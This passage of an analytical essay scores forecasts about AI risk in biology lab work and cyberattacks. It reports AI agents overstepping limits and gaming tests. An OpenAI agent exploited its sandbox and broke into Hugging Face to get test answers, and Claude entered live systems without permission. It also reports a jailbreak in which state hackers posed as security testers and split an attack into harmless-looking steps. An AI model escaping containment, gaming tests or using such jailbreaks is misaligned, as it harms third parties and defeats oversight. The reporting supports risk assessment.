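| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The figures for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The last row compares four people out of 77 with five out of 76, a difference of one person.

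Some results suggest that AI helped. The AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant 19% of the time.

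After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit), and put the chance that AI helps at least a little at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is better treated as suggestive than as the trial's main result.

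### What so few successes can show

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting much higher success rates, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core tasks. When so few people succeed, a trial can easily miss a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success (raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them (raising the rate to about 17%). The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

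The trial gives a more precise estimate of how many people can do the work than of how much AI helps them. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's true success rate. A similar calculation puts AI's effect between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. The 22-point gain the researchers had planned for is therefore very unlikely, but AI may still have doubled a low success rate.

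The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants didn't have to buy anything, build a laboratory, avoid the police or combine the separate tasks into one process, and the virus they produced is generally simpler to make than influenza. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't ask a friend, post a question online, study at home or continue after eight weeks, as a determined attacker could. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, says it isn't yet clear whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

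The trial provided the best evidence that AI models weren't yet much use to beginners in the laboratory, and it is hard to dismiss as the work of AI companies' opponents because developers helped produce it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, helped pay for the trial, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind advised on it. The funders had no authority over the design.

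### Superforecasters, virologists and the size of the gain

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the trial designers' assumption.

| Who | Internet only | With AI | AI multiplies success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
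| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's designers | 19% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters were closest on both success rates. Their median of 8% for the internet group was nearly right, but their 16% for the AI group was about three times the actual rate. The virologists expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

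However, a forecaster can misjudge how many people will succeed and still be right about the difference AI makes. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' imply 2 times. The virologists were closer to the observed ratio of 0.8. They were very close to the trial's post hoc estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks, but the interval for that estimate, 0.69 to 2.35, also includes the superforecasters' ratio.

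Part of this could be because the virologists started at 30%, which leaves less room to double than the superforecasters' 8%. Comparing odds reduces this problem, and the virologists were still closer on that measure. They expected AI to multiply the odds by 1.6, while the superforecasters expected 2.2. In percentage points, though, the superforecasters expected a gain of 8 and the virologists a gain of 10, so the superforecasters were slightly closer to the actual loss of 1.4. The ratios also combine two separate medians, so possibly no individual virologist expected a factor of 1.3.

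The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the AI condition and 0.179 for the internet condition. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really thought alike. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the values were 0.239 and 0.727, so none of the four comparisons met the usual 5% standard. These tests compare averages, so a few very high answers from superforecasters could hide a real difference between the typical superforecaster and the typical expert.

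Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original answers to see how often a pattern recurs. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters still had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, so this order is likely but far from certain.

They also ranked respondents by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to a person's group, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of all 17 virologists missing the top 15. Parry and colleagues admit that their cutoff for the top group was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned one trial, so the result shows at most that virologists did badly on this occasion.

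The virologists' error complicates the skeptics' argument that outsiders underestimate how much skill laboratory work takes. The virologists had the most laboratory skill, yet they thought nearly a third of beginners could manage alone. Perhaps people who have done these procedures for years forget how hard they were to learn.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The trial supports the skeptics' prediction better than their explanation. More than half of the internet group succeeded in growing human cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. The task was supposed to be a good example of tacit knowledge, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Some of the skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people learn side by side can apparently be learned from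 videos.

Assembling DNA went much worse, and much of the problem arose before anyone touched the equipment. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

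That is a success rate of 41% among people with a workable plan, compared with 16% for the whole AI group. Some of the 31 others might have failed at the lab work too, and those who chose correctly were probably more able to begin with. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that the models' mistakes, as well as poor lab technique, kept success low. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced wrong answers that looked plausible.

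Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't recognize bad advice fits these findings well. But better models can remove the obstacle of bad advice, which is a problem for skeptics. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. SecureBio has long warned about this danger, so an independent check would be welcome, but the original errors are recorded in the participants' notebooks.

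Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Still, people who used AI more were no better at growing cells, so Hong and colleagues doubt that more use alone would have helped.

### Experiments on paper

AI seems to help novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

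That study's interval begins at about 2.6, almost exactly where the laboratory trial's interval for a typical task ends. The study measured accuracy on questions and the trial measured finished laboratory work, but the gap is too wide to ignore. Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The Hindustan Times article reports that on SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human. So novices fail to use much of the information a model can provide, even before they start laboratory work.

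Developers' own trials have also mostly tested written answers and plans rather than laboratory work. In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of its Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available points for their plans with AI and 37% without, but no plan was judged fully workable.

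These results are compatible with the Active Site trial because they come from scored written work by more knowledgeable people, using newer models in Anthropic's case. They suggest that AI may help trained people more than beginners, since someone with training can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI with experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as small, short or both. One pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had only ten participants.

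When a developer's employees grade the plans in a trial of their own model, the trial also raises the same worry as a developer's danger ratings, because the company controls the test. The Active Site trial is stronger on this point because its researchers registered the main measure in advance, and cell counts and DNA sequences depend little on a grader's opinion.

### What forecasters expect from the next trial

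Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked them again about the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Forecasters who learned that AI had helped far less than they thought changed their minds less than might be expected, probably because many attributed most of the risk to causes other than novices with chatbots, such as laboratory accidents, which the question included. Those who had been accurate about the trial were also only slightly less worried at the start than the rest, so the forecasters don't divide neatly into accurate skeptics and inaccurate alarmists.

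If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the survey respondents' median forecast for an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The earlier panel of experts had predicted a larger increase if AI merely passed a written virology test. The two surveys had different respondents, but the comparison suggests that forecasters are unsure how test results translate into danger.

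The median forecast for a repeat of the study with newer models was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. Most forecasters had lowered their forecasts after learning the 2025 result.

The forecasters may have overcorrected. If newer models had given all 60 people who requested DNA materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, that would have been about 25 people instead of 12. In the actual trial, four of those 12 completed every core task. At the same rate, about eight of the 77 would have done so, or 11%, a level that forecasters did not expect until 2030. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the weaker participants would have done as well in the lab as the stronger ones, but it leaves out any improvement in models' help with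 the other tasks.

Active Site plans to repeat the experiment, and Righetti wants such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during the first trial. Righetti puts its cost at $1.9 million and says finding people who can run a trial is harder than paying for one. A repeat with only about 150 participants could be misleading. If the true success rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the result by about 3 percentage points.

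### Amodei's window, as worded

Amodei didn't define what it would mean for AI to supply "all the missing pieces", so the verdict depends on which reading one tests.

| Reading | What would count as a hit by July 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the missing knowledge | a model without safeguards gives reliable help with every difficult step | good results on many steps; no public proof for all |
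| Beginners can use it | a laboratory trial finds many more novices succeeding with AI | not with mid-2025 models; no trial with 2026 models |
| People with some training can use it | they complete the whole process with AI and could not without it | higher scores on paper; no laboratory trial |
| Somebody carries out an attack | investigators trace a large biological attack to AI help | no publicly known case; Amodei did not predict one |

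The knowledge reading is closest to his words. The models in the Active Site trial, which began a month before the two-year mark, often got a computer-based step wrong, so AI could not be relied on for every piece at the start of the window. By December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that major models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. By the end of the window, AI had corrected several of the errors seen in the trial, but nobody has shown publicly that it could supply the remaining pieces.

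If Amodei's forecast is read as a claim about novices, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a useful standard for judging it, though Righetti published the paper two years after the testimony. He assumed that about 1% of people with a science or engineering degree could already make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and treated a 10-point rise, to 11%, as cause for concern. The 2025 trial used easier tasks, and its result is compatible with a gain of at most about 7 percentage points. On this reading, Amodei's forecast had not come true by the start of the period it covered.

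Amodei's condition about safeguards also makes his forecast harder to score. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections in 2025, so the forecast arguably no longer applied to their public models. The trial avoided this problem by turning the filters off. The same reasoning doesn't extend to models that anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards. Amodei had warned in 2023 that people might misuse such models if they became powerful enough.

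The phrase "substantial risk" also commits Amodei to little. If he meant 20% and the capability didn't arrive, his Brier score would be 0.04, which is good. If it did arrive, his score would be 0.64, and a skeptic who had given it 5% would score 0.90. Neither Amodei nor the skeptics who answered him in 2023 gave a number, so these scores are hypothetical, and they depend heavily on an outcome that is still unknown.

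The skeptics were more accurate about how much AI helped beginners in mid-2025. But they had set no deadline, and the trial tested only a small part of their case, because it supplied the materials and stopped well short of making a weapon. The deadline for Amodei's forecast has passed, but researchers could still test part of it by repeating the laboratory trial with models released before July 25, 2026, with the filters off. They can do this only while the companies keep those models available.

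## Who was right about AI-enabled cyberattacks?

By late 2025, developers were reporting that some criminals and spies had tried using language models to attack real computers. Metaculus forecasters had given a fairly modest AI-assisted attack a high chance of happening before 2025, and the question resolved no. But a crowd that expected rapid AI progress underestimated how well models would do on a hacking test. Skeptics were right that Anthropic gave outsiders little proof of its most dramatic claim about AI-run espionage. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems without being told to. The public debate had mostly been about criminals and spies, and the only crowd known to have forecast a date for this kind of break-in expected it in 2028.

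### Three questions that closed before 2025

Metaculus ran three questions about harm from AI cyberattacks by the end of 2024, and all three resolved no. The table gives the crowd's last forecast on each question and its average forecast, calculated from the baseline score.

| Event before 2025 | Last forecast | Recovered average | Brier score of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major attack that uses a language model "in some important way" | 0.4% | 44% | 0.19 |
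| Theft of over $10 million of intellectual property, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | 1% | 22% | 0.05 |
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | 0.5% | 3% | 0.001 |

The 129 people who answered Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) were much more worried than their final forecast of 0.4% suggests. The 66 who answered Metaculus' *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property* (2023) were about half as worried as that group. Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property*, a copy of the theft question on a site where people bet play money, also resolved no.

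The crowd was more worried at the start than these averages suggest. If forecasters thought the danger was steady and lowered their probability of each event only as the deadline approached, their first probability for "no" was the square of the recovered average. For the language-model attack, that is 0.56², or 0.31, which gives an opening forecast of 69% for an attack. The same calculation gives 39% for the theft and 7% for the disaster.

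We can check the assumption against an old copy of the theft question by dschwarz and will_aldred. If the assumption is right, the crowd's forecasts in mid-October 2024 should have been about 6% for the theft and 1% for the disaster. The copy shows 5% and 1%. It also shows a mean of 10% for the theft, twice the median, so a few people still gave it a much higher probability than the rest did.

Three non-events are weak evidence that these opening forecasts were alarmist. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the events independent, there was still about an 18% chance that none of them would happen (0.31 × 0.61 × 0.93). The chance is higher if the events tend to occur together, up to 31%.

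The gap between 44% and 3% comes largely from how severe the harm had to be. The rules, as copied in Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, set a low bar. An attack counted as "major" if it caused at least one death or $10 million in damage, or if it left a hospital, government facility or company worth $100 million unable to carry out its basic functions at any point.

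Hackers were already causing that much damage without AI. Manifold's background to the infrastructure question mentions a ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, for several days in 2021, and another that disrupted England's National Health Service for weeks in 2022. (Ransomware blocks access to a victim's files until the victim pays.) Either attack would have been severe enough, so the main uncertainty was whether credible sources would report that a language model had played an important part. Hackers rarely explain how they work, so the "no" may partly reflect the limits of what investigators could find out. The rules also didn't specify how much a language model had to contribute. One trader asked whether a flood of phishing emails written by a language model would count.

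Forecasts were lower when AI had to do more of the work. In September 2024, traders on Manifold gave 30% to the broad question about language models. They gave 16% to a hack in which a language model did most of the technical work and the targets lost over $10 million. Metaculus ran a version of the broad question with a September 30, 2024 deadline. Its 32 forecasters, who may have included bots, gave 35%, for a Brier score of 0.12.

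### The hacking scores that companies did publish

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the best score an AI model would achieve by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. The model had to complete each task without being told the intermediate steps. The best score was 35% when respondents made their forecasts. Their median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%.

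Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and suggested two reasons for the error. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and just said the test looked hard. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might be good at attacking real systems, and the company would face more scrutiny.

The second reason makes the error harder to interpret, because the survey could count only reported scores. A respondent who expected models to reach 80%, but expected companies not to report it, might have answered 60%. That person would have been right about the technology but wrong about the companies, which didn't hide dangerous abilities, at least on Cybench. Respondents who reasoned this way expected developers to hide such abilities, whereas critics of hype expect developers to exaggerate them.

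### An espionage campaign that Anthropic said AI had run

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* said the company had caught Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

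The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They split the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Humans chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data, while a person approved each move to a more serious stage. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

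The company's examples fit that estimate. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a human for five to twenty minutes. In both, the human accounted for at most 14% of the total working time.

But these hours leave out the work of building the system that instructed Claude and passed results between stages. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that humans did it. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented data or claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic admitted this in its report and called it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein thought the same operation would have needed a team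 of about ten without AI. "80% to 90%" is a reasonable description of the attack once it was under way, but counting the preparation would lower the figure.

### What the critics disputed

Security researchers complained most about the missing evidence. A report of this kind normally lists indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published none, and that the techniques it described were ordinary and already detectable. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had stepped in.

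Others questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun of Meta said Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt" in a post quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released its own language models openly. Anthropic used the report to argue that defenders need Claude, but it also had to admit that spies had got past Claude's safeguards.

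Anthropic's record gave critics some reason to be suspicious. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex software flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan showed that Opus appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton then said he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes academics who mostly doubted how autonomous the AI was, but not the danger. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90% figure hard to believe and thought existing automation could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but likely overstated, and was still concerned because such tools make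 espionage easier. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was more worried that AI had largely coordinated them.

A columnist for SC Media wrote that exposures of state espionage are usually corroborated through coordination with government agencies, statements from victims and analysis by independent researchers. Outsiders have supplied some of this, but none of it seems to confirm the 80–90% figure. MITRE, an American nonprofit, includes the campaign in its widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns. The entry names a "likely China nexus" group and otherwise repeats Anthropic's account, so it shows that specialists took the claim seriously but adds no evidence for it.

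The best independent support concerns different hackers. On October 8, 2025, a month before Anthropic's report, the security company Volexity published the technical traces of a group it believed was linked to China. Volexity was highly confident that the group was using language models, partly because some of the hackers' decisions made no sense. It warned that no single clue can prove such use, which is also a reason to be careful with the "no" on the Metaculus question.

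The modest version of Anthropic's claim, that state-linked hackers were using AI for much of their routine work under human supervision, is probably true. The stronger version depends on logs that only Anthropic and the people it chose have seen. Few critics denied that hackers were using AI, and they could call the report unproven without estimating what share of the work AI did.

### Marcus' "low confidence" prediction

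In January 2025, Gary Marcus warned in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that a large cyberattack "may well" happen that year, with generative AI among its main causes. He listed this under "low confidence, but worth discussing". In the same post, he admitted that AI misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

Marcus described the danger differently in an essay for Politico. He explained in *Could 2025 see the largest cyberattack* that the essay was about a "small but very real possibility" that 2025 would bring the worst cyberattack in history, perhaps with help from generative AI. "May well" suggests a higher probability than "small", and an attack can be large without being the worst ever.

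Nothing in the evidence suggests that AI helped cause the worst cyberattack in history in 2025. Marcus's milder prediction is harder to judge. Anthropic called the espionage campaign large-scale, and AI clearly had a causal role if the company's account is right. But the attackers breached only a handful of their 30 targets, and nobody has published an estimate of the damage. A grader could mark Marcus right based on the number of targets, but would probably mark him wrong based on losses.

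Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) stood at 19% in November 2025, based on only three forecasters. If Marcus had meant 19%, his Brier score would be 0.04 if the question resolved "no" and 0.66 if it resolved "yes".

At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. He didn't mention the cyberattack. He can reasonably grade his confident predictions separately, but readers need the others to judge his calibration. If the predictions he called uncertain came true as often as the confident ones, his labels would be uninformative.

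### Observed use up to late 2026

Klein described how misuse of Claude changed during 2025. In March, hackers were copying text out of the chatbot to build malware and phishing messages. Later they used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write scripts faster. In an operation Anthropic identified in June, humans still directed each step. By September, the company saw what Klein called its most autonomous case yet. OpenAI's findings from October 2025 were less dramatic. They included attackers using its models to build basic prototypes of the software that controls infected computers. OpenAI rated these prototypes as low to medium in maturity.

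When Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, it predicted that the techniques would spread. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, links 37 of Anthropic's labels for groups the company tracks to its September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, and one to the espionage report. This is consistent with the prediction but is weak evidence for it. The later report covers misuse in general, so some of the groups may not be hackers, and a company that searches harder will find more groups even if the number of groups hasn't changed. A label also doesn't show that anybody suffered a loss.

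Forecasters who expected harm from AI agents seem to have expected it too soon. In the spring of 2023, 43 people on Metaculus forecast when an AI agent like Auto-GPT would first be reported to have been used to do significant real-world harm (*When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have*, 2023). Their median date was May 5, 2024, and they gave a 25% chance to a date after January 13, 2025. The question was still awaiting resolution in the latest available version of its page. If the espionage campaign of September 2025 was the first case that qualifies, the median was 16 months early. The error would be smaller if an earlier incident qualifies, and larger if "significant harm" is defined strictly enough to exclude the campaign.

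Few experts have published probabilities for cyber harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and high-performing forecasters. A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Respondents estimated the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026, then estimated it again assuming AI had made the most powerful kind of break-in code widely available. Their median probability roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

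That forecast will be hard to score. If AI hasn't made such code widely available, the higher probability never applied. If it has, a year without a worm would still be likely under either probability, assuming both are fairly low. The researchers who ran the survey also concluded that the main obstacle to such worms is writing code that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, takes control of a machine and works against widely used software. If they are right, a test of that ability would be more informative about worms than a general hacking score.

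### Mythos and restricted access

The GPT-2 question came up again in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because developers limited who could use their best hacking models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an apparent break in the trend. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, also found in May 2026 that progress on its cyber tasks had been faster than the earlier trend. This supports the claim that the models had become much better at hacking.

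This doesn't show that the most capable models have made the world less safe. Epoch AI expects that they have so far mainly helped defenders, probably because access to them is limited. Its evidence is a large increase in the number of serious software flaws disclosed and repaired. Some of that increase could come from people searching harder, and attackers could also have found the flaws that defenders find with AI.

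Skeptics could cite the repaired flaws as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, and developers could answer that restricting access limited the damage. The developers' argument was weak for GPT-2, which people hardly misused even after its full release. It is more plausible for Mythos, but nobody can test it while access stays limited. The best test will come when models that anyone can download match Mythos's capabilities. Epoch AI finds it hard to say when that will be, because a break in the trend makes the past gap between restricted and downloadable models a poor guide.

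### Agents that broke in without being told to

The break-in at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, began as an OpenAI test of whether its system could find known flaws in software. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the system instead exploited a bug in the software meant to confine it, reached the internet and tried to get the test's answers from Hugging Face. The Debrief (2026) reported that on the way it broke into the computer of an OpenAI customer. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13 and notes that OpenAI failed to detect it for days.

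METR, which investigated the case, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

The evidence for the Hugging Face intrusion is much stronger than for the espionage campaign. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and described it as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that had reached internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI then admitted responsibility, even though it was embarrassing. Nobody has to rely on a developer's private logs to believe that AI agents can carry out a real attack by themselves. The intrusion makes it hard to keep calling autonomous attacks hype, but it doesn't prove that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign of September 2025, since the models of July 2026 were newer.

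Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The company found three incidents in which Claude had got onto the open internet from an outside partner's test environment and entered an organization's live systems without permission.

That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. If every run carried the same risk, a company that made 100,000 runs would have an 88% chance of at least one incident. The risk surely varied between runs, because an agent can only get out where somebody has left a gap, but the calculation helps explain how a rare failure can happen early. Someone who watched a few hundred tests would probably have seen no incidents.

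People disagreed about what to call the behavior. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the OpenAI system was "definitely rogue", because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Stephen Casper of Harvard saw poor supervision as part of the cause. He was struck by OpenAI's statement that it had since begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, which implied that it hadn't done so before.

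The case also reversed the usual argument about threshold classifications, because two of OpenAI's critics said it had rated the danger too low. Critics of hype would have predicted that the developer would be eager to announce a danger and outsiders would hold back. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the model looked "awfully like" it met OpenAI's definition of "critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that this was the plain reading. OpenAI first gave that rating on September 1, to GPT-6 Astra, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

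### Who had expected an accidental break-in?

Neither side in the dispute over the espionage report was discussing an attack like the one in July. Anthropic had warned that hackers would misuse its model, and LeCun, Card and Beaumont were responding to that warning. OpenAI and Anthropic had both described the behavior behind the July attack earlier, when they disclosed that their systems sometimes tried to cheat on tests or evade controls. But they were reporting what had happened in testing and didn't forecast when such an attempt would reach somebody else's computers. The Institute for Security and Technology matches the incidents to a list of signs that people are losing control of AI, such as a system that pursues its goal in a way its designers didn't intend. The list is useful, but it has no dates or probabilities to score.

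Small crowds on Metaculus did give numbers. The table converts each forecast into a yearly chance, on the assumption that the danger was steady.

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an AI independently gaining unauthorized access to another computer system before 2033 | October 2024 | 95% | 31% |
| The same before 2025 | December 2024 | 5% | 57% |
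| An AI gains unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment | November 2025 | median date of November 20, 2028 | 21% |

The forecast for the end of 2024 comes from Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which stayed open for a single day. The question resolved no, but the 5% forecast shouldn't count as foresight. Only three weeks were left in the year, and a 5% chance every three weeks would mean a 57% chance over a full year. Probably few of the 29 forecasters believed that, as people often write 5% when they mean "unlikely".

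The 16 people who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated* (2025) predicted too late a date. They gave only a 25% chance that it would happen before April 8, 2027. Assuming a constant risk over time, their median implies about a 14% chance by mid-July 2026, for a Brier score of 0.74 if the Hugging Face attack counts. The crowd that gave 95% before 2033 did better. Under the same assumption, its forecast implies a median date of September 2026, within two months of the attack, though the real median would have been later if those forecasters expected the risk to grow.

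In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* also gave an 88% chance that this would happen before 2033. Platform users had therefore mostly expected the event but disagreed about when it would happen. None of these open questions has a known ruling on the July attack, and a strict judge could object that the agents weren't acting "independently" because they were working on a hacking test.

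Forecasting questions about more serious accidents are still open. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems* showed a 61% chance that, by the end of 2045, a deployed AI system would autonomously enter a dangerous restricted system, such as the controls of a power grid. In October 2025, Metaculus showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40% chance of one that kills 1,000 or causes $200 billion in damage. The Metaculus questions cover all AI malfunctions, including those unrelated to hacking. Nothing published about the Hugging Face attack suggests losses close to either Metaculus threshold.
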